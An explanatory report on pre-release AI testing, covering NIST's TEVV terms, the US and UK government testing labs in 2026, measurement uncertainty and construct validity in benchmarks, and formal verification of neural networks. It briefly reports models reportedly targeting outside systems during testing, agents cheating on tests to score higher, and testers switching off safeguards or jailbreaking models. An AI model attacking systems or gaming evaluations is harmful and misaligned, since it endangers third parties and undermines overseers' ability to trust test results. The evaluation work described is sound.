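# Testing AI models before release: what measurement can and cannot establish

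## What testing before release is, and who does it

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer makes it available to its intended users. Developers do most of this testing. Private research groups and companies do some, as do two government laboratories: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that has been renamed twice. Testers ask the model questions, give it tasks on simulated computer networks, try to trick it into behaviour that its safety training is meant to prevent, and occasionally run trials with people to see how much the model helps them.

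Release is a sensible dividing line because it changes the kind of evidence people can collect. Before release, a tester can fix the conditions, repeat the same task fifty times, and change one thing at a time, and the developer can still keep the model back if the results look bad. After release, people use the model for purposes that no tester thought of. Somebody with access to the records can observe what happens, but nobody controls the conditions, and withdrawing the model is hard, or close to impossible if its trained parameters are free to download. In practice, the line is not always clear. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of US organizations, so the model was in real use while most of the world had no access to it. Control before release can also fail. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* mentions an Australian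 government website among the outside systems that AI models reportedly targeted during testing.

### Four words and a customer-service assistant

American government documents group testing, evaluation, verification and validation under the name TEVV. People often treat the four words as synonyms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has been trying to distinguish them, most clearly in its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV.

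Evaluation is the broadest of the four terms. It means using a documented method to determine whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a type of evaluation that determines one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified procedure that somebody else could repeat. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a specific intended use.

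Suppose an online kitchen appliance shop orders an AI assistant to answer its customers. The shop's specification requires the assistant to state the 30-day refund rule correctly at least 95% of the time, reply within three seconds while 1,000 customers are writing at once, and hand over to a member of staff whenever a customer asks for one. (The shop and its numbers are invented, but the kinds of test are NIST's examples.)

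The supplier first tests the assistant. It runs 500 stored questions about refunds and counts the replies that match the approved answers, say 485. It sends 1,000 queries at once and times the replies. It simulates 100 customers asking for a human and counts how many the assistant hands over. Each test produces a number but does not determine whether that number is good or bad.

Verification means comparing those numbers with the specification. The shop asked for at least 95%, and 485 out of 500 is 97%, so that requirement is met. If the other two are met as well, the supplier has built what the shop ordered.

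Then a customer writes that her kettle stopped working on day 40. The assistant replies that refunds end after 30 days. This is true, and it is the approved answer, but it doesn't help her, because she has a warranty claim and the specification never mentioned warranties. She calls the phone line, as do a few hundred others, although the shop bought the assistant to reduce calls. Validation would have caught this, because the shop lets real customers bring real problems to the assistant and checks whether it does the job. This assistant fails validation despite passing every verification check. An assistant can also fail verification because it takes four seconds to reply, even though customers may not mind the wait.

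All of that is evaluation. Evaluation also includes some things that are not tests, such as interviewing the phone staff or comparing two suppliers before choosing one.

The distinction matters most for general-purpose models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unlike verification, validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the needs of the system's owner, as NIST notes. According to NIST, the developer has deep insight into the model but knows little about how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. So before release, a developer can verify the model against its own requirements, but can validate it only for uses it has picked in advance. A shop that uses the model for customer service will have to find out for itself whether it helps customers.

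None of these definitions is final. The 2025 outline is a plan for a draft, which NIST intends to submit to the private-sector committees that write voluntary standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reported in June 2026 that a task group of outside organizations would work on the draft, with tools for determining whether AI systems "meet design requirements" (verification) and "are sufficient for intended uses" (validation). In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), which sets out a method for designing tailored assessments. NIST listed the definitions of these same four terms first among its points for comment. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026, so the wording could still change. A large change seems unlikely for verification and validation at least, since NIST took both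 from ISO 9000, a general quality-management standard.

### What exactly is under test

A model is the trained network by itself. A system is the model together with the operator's instructions, the tools the model can call, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and the people using it. The shop's assistant is a system, and the model inside it might be the same one that a bank uses to summarise contracts. A test of the model alone provides rather little information about either product. In NIST's security example, an organization that examines only the model, and reports the result as the security of the whole system, has left out the infrastructure on which the system runs.

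A joint test from July 2026 shows how far a model can differ from the product the public uses. UK AISI and the US centre measured how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack computer systems, and compared it with leading US models. One part of the test used 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%. But the testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so an ordinary subscriber would not get the performance behind the 76.2% score without first defeating them. The difference between the tested model and what the public can use is smaller for Kimi K3, because it is an open-weight model, and anyone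 can download its parameters and build a system around them with no filters.

Was it wrong, then, to switch the safeguards off? No, because the testers wanted to know the models' maximum capability, and a filter that blocks the answer hides the capability. Other aims need other conditions. There are three separate things to find out about a model before release:

- Its capability, meaning what it can do when somebody tries hard to get the best out of it. Testers remove obstacles and supply good tools.
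- The strength of its safeguards, meaning how reliably refusal training and filters stop a user who wants harmful help. Testers leave everything switched on and attack it.
- Its tendency to misbehave, meaning what it does when nobody has requested anything harmful and an honest way of doing the job was open to it. Testers set an ordinary task and watch.

A tester of the shop's assistant might check whether it can write a convincing scam email in the shop's name, whether a customer with a clever cover story could get it to write one, and whether it makes up a refund rule to get rid of an impatient customer. A good result on one of these checks gives little assurance about the other two.

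The Kimi K3 assessment covers two of them. On capability, UK AISI and the US centre concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, "when directed to do so and given initial network access". On safeguards, they found that the model helped with offensive work without any pushback. The capability finding is limited to directed attacks, so it does not establish whether Kimi K3 would ever attack a network undirected, which is a question about tendency.

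DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous applications, likewise gives results on capability and safeguards. Scale AI built it with the US centre and ran about 30 leading models on it. On capability, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the models were right about half the time, and the best of them about 67% of the time. On safeguards, Scale found that models answered most of the questions they had themselves classed as potentially dual-use. These are the company's own figures for its own product, so the finding would benefit from an independent check. Measuring tendency requires other evidence, such as research on how AI agents try to cheat on standardized tests to score higher, which NIST (2026) listed in a March briefing.

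### Who tests, and what they get to see

Developers have the most access to a model. They can examine its internals and test it from the first day of training for as long as their launch plans allow. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. They also have a product to sell, which is the usual argument for outside testing.

UK AISI was founded in 2023. It routinely tests advanced models before their public release, with the developers' consent, and has no regulatory powers. By most accounts it is the stronger of the two government laboratories. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding at almost six times that of the American centre, with more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the budget ratio at about eight to one, with the American centre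 allocated $10 million a year. Transformer added that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that the American centre found. This suggests that UK AISI finds more, but the evidence is limited because the American agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, so a finding could reach a developer and never appear in a card.

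The American centre opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with it since the Biden years. The agency said in the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. It added that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that the centre can thoroughly examine capabilities relevant to national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and assessment after release.

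According to NIST's March briefing, the memoranda of understanding give the centre privileged access to models before and after deployment. They also give it a waiver of the developer's terms of service, which would otherwise forbid staff to jailbreak a model (trick it past its safeguards) or probe it for security holes. Specialists from elsewhere in government contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members include the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Their help matters because a small civilian office is unlikely to employ its own weapons chemists.

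Private evaluators work with the government under a different sort of contract. NIST named METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, along with Scale AI, the research organization RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities. Most of what NIST listed under these contracts goes to the government, such as private sets of test questions and proprietary data on how AI is spreading. NIST listed privileged access to models only under the memoranda. One of the contracts with evaluators produced DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that no model could have seen them in training.

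The time UK AISI gets with a model depends on what each developer will grant. In the US, NIST's May announcement gave no length of access. The only public figure comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, in which President Trump asked companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That wording sets no minimum. The details are presumably in the testing framework that the administration completed in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it. Around the end of October, the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to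 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An outsider who hears that the government tested a model before release therefore cannot tell how long it had the model.

### The government laboratories at the end of 2026

The American centre's newest name reflects a government-wide change in vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The new term does not mean that any system has crossed a threshold. NIST's web page *SI measurement and evaluation* now traces the agency's work on "SI" back to the late 1960s, when the systems matched fingerprints. The centre's role has barely changed either. NIST's page *Center for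 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

The public now gets to read less of the centre's work. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in June 2026, in a story syndicated by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Citing people familiar with the matter, the Journal said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the executive order into effect. The centre continued testing internally. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

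Later accounts differ on the date of the halt. Transformer also put it in June, but the Associated Press wrote that Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, which suggests midsummer. On 23 July, the centre published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Most likely, the instruction went out in the first half of June and the Kimi K3 assessment, a joint project with the British on a Chinese model, was an exception. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is slightly too broad, because under its new name the centre has issued guidance, which NIST announced, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The centre has stopped publishing assessments of particular models, which an outsider would need in order to check a developer's account of its own product.

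The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April before the White House removed him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported. Arvind Raman, who heads the parent institute, has run the centre on an interim basis since then. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will lead to softer findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, which is a reasonable argument given its budget of $10 million a year.

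UK AISI still publishes, but it is no longer certain how early it will get new models. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British testers until US agencies had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters dispatch, described Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request therefore seems fairly well established, although no source has been named. The stated reason was to ensure that US systems were secure before American partners received the models.

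Its effect is less clear. Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, explaining that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That explanation is consistent with the request, but also with an ordinary commercial decision. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that same month. Going second could leave British testers with less time rather than no access, if US agencies use most of their 30 days and the developer keeps to its launch date.

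## What it takes to measure a property of an AI model

A number such as Kimi K3's 32.2% on browser vulnerabilities needs several other things before it counts as a measurement. Metrologists, who study measurement, have settled what those things are, mostly for physical quantities such as length and mass. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines the terms, and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) explains how to work out how far off a result might be. Seven international organizations prepared the GUM in 1993 and created the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) in 1997 (JCGM, 2023). The GUM's 2008 edition, *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), gives general rules for "a broad spectrum of measurements", so it doesn't exclude AI models from the outset.

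### Weighing a powder

Suppose a pharmacist weighs out 200 milligrams of a powdered drug. (Her figures are invented.)

An analyst weighing a powdered drug first has to decide what she is measuring. The powder has absorbed moisture from the air, so she could want the mass of the dry drug or the mass of everything on the pan. The quantity she intends to measure is called the measurand. Intention is a fairly recent addition to the definition, and *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* says that analysts therefore have to think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication. What the instrument responds to can differ from what the analyst intended to measure. In an example from JCGM's *2.3 measurand*, somebody wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C, and steel expands as it warms. The reading needs a correction of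 about 0.035 millimetres for a one-metre rod, which is easy to make because engineers know how much steel expands.

The next step is calibration, which links the balance's readings to known masses. The pharmacist puts a 200 mg standard weight on the pan, the balance shows 200.3 mg, and from then on she subtracts 0.3 mg from any reading in that range.

She knows that the standard weight is 200 mg because a calibration laboratory compared it with a more accurate weight. A national institute compared that weight with a still more accurate one, and the chain of comparisons ends at the definition of the kilogram. Her result is traceable because this chain is unbroken, but each link adds a little uncertainty.

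If she weighs the same powder ten times in five minutes, the readings scatter slightly. That scatter shows her repeatability, which is the variation when the same person uses the same balance and procedure over a short interval. If a colleague in another town weighs the powder on a different balance a week later, the difference between their readings shows reproducibility, and it is usually larger. Finally, she combines everything she knows about the possible errors into one statement, such as 200.0 mg ± 0.4 mg at about 95% probability.

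### The same requirements for cyber capability

"Cyber capability" is too loosely defined to be a measurand (the specific quantity a test is meant to measure). It could mean finding a flaw in a program, turning the flaw into a working attack, or moving through a company's network unnoticed. It could also refer to a model's typical performance or its best. The Kimi K3 test did have a measurand, which was roughly how far a given version of the model gets, on average, towards a working attack on 41 known vulnerabilities in one piece of software, with a given set of tools. That quantity is usable, but it is much narrower than "cyber capability". Metrologists call the vagueness that remains in a definition "definitional uncertainty". The total uncertainty of a measurement cannot be smaller than this, however many times a tester runs the model, because extra runs do not make the definition more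 precise.

Test scores also lack a standard unit of capability. A model that scores 60% on a hacking test is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 30%, because the ratio between their scores depends on the mix of tasks. The first 30 points may have come from easy tasks and the next 30 from very hard ones.

No laboratory keeps a reference standard for cyber capability, so measurements of it can't be traced back to one through a chain of calibrations. The nearest substitute is a shared test. In July 2026, NIST began offering one for a few other subjects. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all on datasets it keeps out of reach of training, using the same metrics and scoring. The program started with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.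 A shared test like this lets developers compare models with each other, but it doesn't measure capability in a standard unit.

When one AI model marks another's answers, testers can at least calibrate the grader loosely by having people mark a sample of the same answers and checking how far the two sets of marks agree. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends this check in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators.

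The hardest difference to deal with is that the object being measured changes. The powder has the same mass whoever weighs it, but a model's score depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, how long it may work and which version is running. A developer may also update the model without changing its name. Repeatability is still easy to check by running the test again, though the score will vary a little because most models choose their words partly at random. Reproducibility is harder to check because a second laboratory has to match all those conditions.

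According to the same guide, testers should always score answers in the same way but need not always ask for them in the same way, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and reveal little about what the second could do. So two models, unlike two powders, may need different treatment before a tester can compare them.

For reasons like these, NIST wrote in a draft plan for AI measurement that it did not believe a single meaningful metric or method was possible. *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* describes NIST's current approach, which uses a separate portfolio of measurements for each characteristic, such as accuracy, robustness or security.

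### A worked uncertainty budget

One part of metrology that carries over to AI testing with little change is the uncertainty budget, which lists the sources of error in a result, gives each a size and combines them. Suppose a model scores 62% on a set of cyber questions. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty (points) | Squared |
|---|---|---|
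| Choice of questions | 2.8 | 7.84 |
| Prompt wording | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Grading | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Repeated runs | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Sum of squares | | 15.09 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 3.9 | |
| Expanded uncertainty (k = 2) | 7.8 | |

A standard uncertainty is a standard deviation, the typical distance by which that source alone would shift the score. For repeated runs, the tester runs the same test several times and calculates the spread of the scores. For prompt wording, she calculates the spread across several equally sensible prompts, and for grading, she compares graders. The figure for the choice of questions depends on whether the 62% describes only these questions or the wider population they stand for. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST formalized this distinction in its AI 800-3 guidance.

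If the four sources are independent, the tester squares each figure, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(2.8² + 2.0² + 1.5² + 1.0²) = √15.09 ≈ 3.9 points

Simply adding the four figures would give 7.3, which is too pessimistic, because independent errors rarely all push in the same direction at once. The last step is to multiply by a coverage factor, k, a number larger than one that turns the combined uncertainty into an expanded one, to use the definition that IAS (2022), an accreditation body, takes from the VIM. Accredited laboratories normally use k = 2, which gives a confidence level of about 95%, according to ISOBudgets' *How to determine coverage factor k*. That assumes the combined error roughly follows a bell curve. The result is then 62% ± 7.8 points, or about 54% to 70%. (If a developer had set a danger threshold at 65%, its release rules would have to provide for a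 result that straddles the line.)

One use of the budget is to show which changes would most reduce the uncertainty. Eliminating the scatter between runs would cut the combined figure only from 3.9 to 3.8. Using four times as many questions would halve the first entry to 1.4 and reduce the total to 3.0. A report that based its error bars only on repeated runs would give ± 2 points and look far more precise than it is. Physical laboratories make this mistake too. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* suggests that results for the same measurand often seem to disagree because laboratories leave out a component and so understate the uncertainty.

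The tester should also check the assumption that the errors are independent. An awkward prompt might lead the model to lay out its answers strangely, which might then confuse the grader. If those two errors always moved together, the tester would have to add 2.0 and 1.5 before squaring, and the expanded uncertainty would rise from 7.8 to 9.2 points.

Weak elicitation (testing a model without the prompts, tools or computing budget that would bring out its full ability) does not belong in this sum. It nearly always lowers the score, whereas the four errors in the table could have gone either way. Suppose the model that scored 62% would have reached 75% with a debugger and more time. The interval of 54% to 70% does not include that value. Entering the 13 missing points as a fifth source would widen the interval to about 35% to 89%, wrongly treating the poor tools as if they might have inflated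 the score by a similar amount.

The GUM's approach to a known bias is to correct the result and include the uncertainty of the correction. This works for the steel rod, but nobody has an equivalent of the expansion coefficient for an AI model. The tester can try better tools and see how far the score rises, though she may still miss something. She can also narrow the measurand to "score with this prompt and these tools", which removes the bias by giving up the claim about full ability, or report the 62% as a lower bound on what the model could do. Even the lower bound needs care, since the International Network's guide warns that elicitation can overfit, for example when a tester tunes the prompt to the test questions.

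### From a concept to a claim

An uncertainty budget describes how precise a test's results are. It doesn't establish whether the test measures the property it is reported to measure, which is a question of construct validity.

GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, illustrates the steps. The concept is mathematical reasoning, which the definition narrows to multi-step reasoning. The test consists of grade-school word problems with short answers, and the model scores a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one. Someone may then claim that the model "can reason mathematically". Each step can fail separately. The definition leaves out proofs. The score may also depend on whether the model writes its answer in the expected format. The claim may extend well beyond school problems to untested areas such as engineering.

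In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring ideology, democracy and media bias, which people define differently and cannot observe directly. Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that links the word to things an observer could detect. The instruments are the question sets, marking guidelines, graders and scoring rules. The measurements are the numbers the instruments produce.

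Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team would first choose the groups, then find patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The definition is then the number of such patterns in the system's output. The team decides who will count them (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or paid crowdworkers) and writes their instructions only after settling the definition. Because the definition is separate from the method of counting, people who can't read code can argue with it. They might point out that the list omits slurs, or that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning too.

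According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one, and they may have decided differently. Mathematics tests have a similar problem. MATH was designed with "problem-solving abilities" in mind, and FrontierMath was designed with contributions to research in mind, so a model could do well on the first and badly on the second without contradiction.

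Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for judging whether an instrument is valid. The simplest is whether the test looks reasonable, and a better one is whether it covers the important parts of the concept. Others require data. A cyber test should broadly agree with other good tests of cyber capability (convergent validity), and it should not agree too closely with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If it ranks models in exactly the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, it may be measuring general knowledge instead. Wallach and colleagues cite a real case in which mathematics scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks. The remaining kinds of evidence are whether the scores confirm what people already know about the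 concept, whether they predict outside events, and how the measuring affects people.

Hacking seems easier to score than stereotyping, since an attack either works or it doesn't. But "cyber capability" is also a contested phrase, and using 41 vulnerabilities in one browser engine to represent it is a choice about what it means. The framework applies in full to that choice. Wallach and colleagues are less helpful on how much evidence is enough. They concede that there is no definitive answer and ask only for more evidence when the stakes are higher.

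### How well existing benchmarks do

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers take these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about each.

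About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, which is better than Wallach and colleagues' complaint might suggest, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from easily available datasets, and another 27% took some of them from such datasets.

Questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers, which are hard for language models.

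Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a budget like the one above would have been well beyond normal practice. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample consists of academic papers, so it does not directly show how carefully a government laboratory designs its private tests, but it is still relevant to releases because developers and outside evaluators often use public benchmarks. The first of the review's eight recommendations already appears in official guidance. The International Network's guide tells evaluators, in almost the same words as Bean and colleagues, to give a precise definition, state what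 it excludes and measure its components separately.

### NIST's open questions and its draft method

The US testing centre, then called CAISI, identified a similar problem. In a post on its blog, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote that evaluators often don't say exactly what they measured, let alone whether their results are valid. The post lists problems that they regard as unsolved, and is unusually frank for one published by an agency that runs such tests.

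Some of the problems Keller and colleagues raise concern validity. They ask how evaluators can establish that a test measures the intended concept, and which designs can separate a model's best or worst performance from its average reliability. They also ask how much scores depend on the choice of prompt, and how much of the test the model saw during training. Other questions are when one AI system can reliably grade another, and whether a model's written reasoning or internal activity could give better measurements than its answers alone.

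Test results can also be hard to interpret. Many lack error bars, and many lack a baseline. For example, it is hard to say whether a diagnostic tool's 70% accuracy is good without knowing how accurate physicians are on the same cases. Evaluators have no settled way to combine different tests or resolve conflicts between them, and they have not agreed on what a report should contain.

The last group concerns measurement in the field, including how to measure what an AI system changes in the world over time and how to involve the people it affects. The most important item in the post for pre-release testing is how well pre-deployment evaluations predict a system's usefulness, risk and impact after deployment. If nobody knows this, a careful measurement before release may accurately describe how the system did on the test without showing what will happen once it is deployed.

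NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework offers a method for some of this. Each organization builds its own assessment instead of following a standard list of tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages of this process: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The finished assessment, also called a "TEVV-Athlon", tests the system using what NIST calls Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes Blocks as targeted measurement domains.

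NIST's draft constructs a sample assessment to illustrate the method. The appliance shop with the customer-service assistant can serve the same purpose here:

1. Articulate and organize. The shop writes down why it wants the assistant, which is to reduce phone calls without annoying customers.
2. Define and construct. It decides what "reducing calls" means, perhaps the share of customers who don't phone within a week of a chat. That share and the accuracy of refund advice could each be a Block. A trial with 200 real customers could be an Event, and the call log and a grading program could be Tools.
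3. Apply and measure. It runs the trial and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It compares the results. If the refund answers are 97% correct but calls have not fallen, something is missing from the tests or from the assistant, and the shop goes looking for it (warranties, in this case).

A shop that started from a ready-made benchmark would probably have stopped at the 97% figure. Marks reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target, and that it recommends several complementary methods, including real-world tests. But if two shops use this flexibility to build their own assessments, their results can't be compared, which is the problem metrology tries to prevent. The framework therefore suits a buyer with one use in mind better than a government that wants to rank models.

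### Whether measurement needs a unit

A sceptic could say that metrology is the wrong framework for testing AI models because cyber capability, unlike mass, has no unit. On this view, words like "measurand" and "calibration" make what is really an exam mark sound like a physical measurement.

Metrologists do not insist on units, though. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations* has an entry for ordinal quantities, which people can put in order but cannot meaningfully add or divide. One example is the Rockwell hardness of steel. A machine presses a hard point into the metal with a set force, the depth of the dent gives a number, and laboratories check their machines against reference blocks. In a 2021 draft of the vocabulary's next edition, BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, still counted properties that people can compare "only by order" as quantities. So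 the lack of a unit does not rule out measurement, but cyber testing so far also lacks the fixed procedure and stable reference block that hardness testing has.

Educational and psychological testing offers a second reply. A mathematics exam has no unit either, but examiners collect evidence that the marks support a particular use: that the questions cover the syllabus, that two markers agree, and that students with high marks do better on the course that follows. Bean and colleagues note that construct validity began in this field as a way to test for things like personality that nobody can verify directly. Evidence for one use does not validate an exam in general, so marks that are good evidence for admission to an engineering degree may be poor evidence for hiring a nurse. NIST (2025) tried something comparable with AI in a pilot that combined annotators' judgements with testers' impressions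 of the systems, as indicators of broader characteristics.

This second reply defeats the objection as it stands, since people clearly do measure useful things without units. But AI testers who rely on it have a lot of work to do, because a test without a unit depends entirely on the evidence for the claims people base on it.

Some of that evidence will be harder to get for models than for people. Human abilities tend to occur together. Somebody who can answer difficult questions about network security can usually set up a firewall, so an exam can stand in for the job. A model may answer the questions but fail to set up the firewall, and Wallach and colleagues warn against applying tests designed for humans to AI without rethinking them. A developer about to release a model also has no outcomes for that model, whereas the makers of a university entrance exam can follow students for years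 and adjust the exam. The developer has to rely on outcomes from earlier models and hope that the relationship between score and outcome has stayed the same.

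## What proof and sampling theory can guarantee

A test score measures a model's performance on the inputs a tester tried, and any claim about other inputs is an inference. Mathematics can make some of these inferences rigorous. A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including untested ones. Sampling theory can use a run of tests without a failure to set an upper limit on how often the model fails.

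### Proving a bound for every input

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output stays within stated bounds for every input in a defined set. A network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and one hidden unit is enough to show the method. The hidden unit computes h = ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network's output is y = x − h, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6.

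A tester could try x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and would never see an output above 0.5. That leaves infinitely many values untried. A proof deals with all of them by splitting the problem at the point where the ReLU switches on:

- If x is at most 0.5, then 2x − 1 is zero or negative. So h = 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, then h = 2x − 1. So y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

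Every permitted input falls into one of these cases, so the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.4, the same reasoning would have led to a counterexample, x = 0.5.

According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), activation functions such as ReLU are the only nonlinear part of a network. Each ReLU can be on or off, and once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, only linear arithmetic is left, which computers handle well. But each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check.

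In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid much of the splitting. Their program extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to search for an input that violates the requirement. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent. In the small network, it might provisionally hold 2x − 1 = 0.4 and h = 0, which cannot both be true, and then repair the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into cases only if the repairs don't resolve the mismatch, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many ReLUs never need splitting.

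Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. Its main case study was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and one output for each of five possible pieces of advice. A typical property is that the network must, or must not, give certain advice anywhere in a specified range of flight situations. Some of the original proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

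Newer tools rely more on bounds. In the small network, h is never less than x − 0.5, whichever side of the switch x is on. So y = x − h is never more than 0.5, and the two cases don't need to be checked separately. The tool has to choose its bound well, because h ≥ 0 alone would show only that y is at most 1. For a deep network, a tool calculates linear bounds layer by layer and adjusts their slopes to tighten the result. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

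### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

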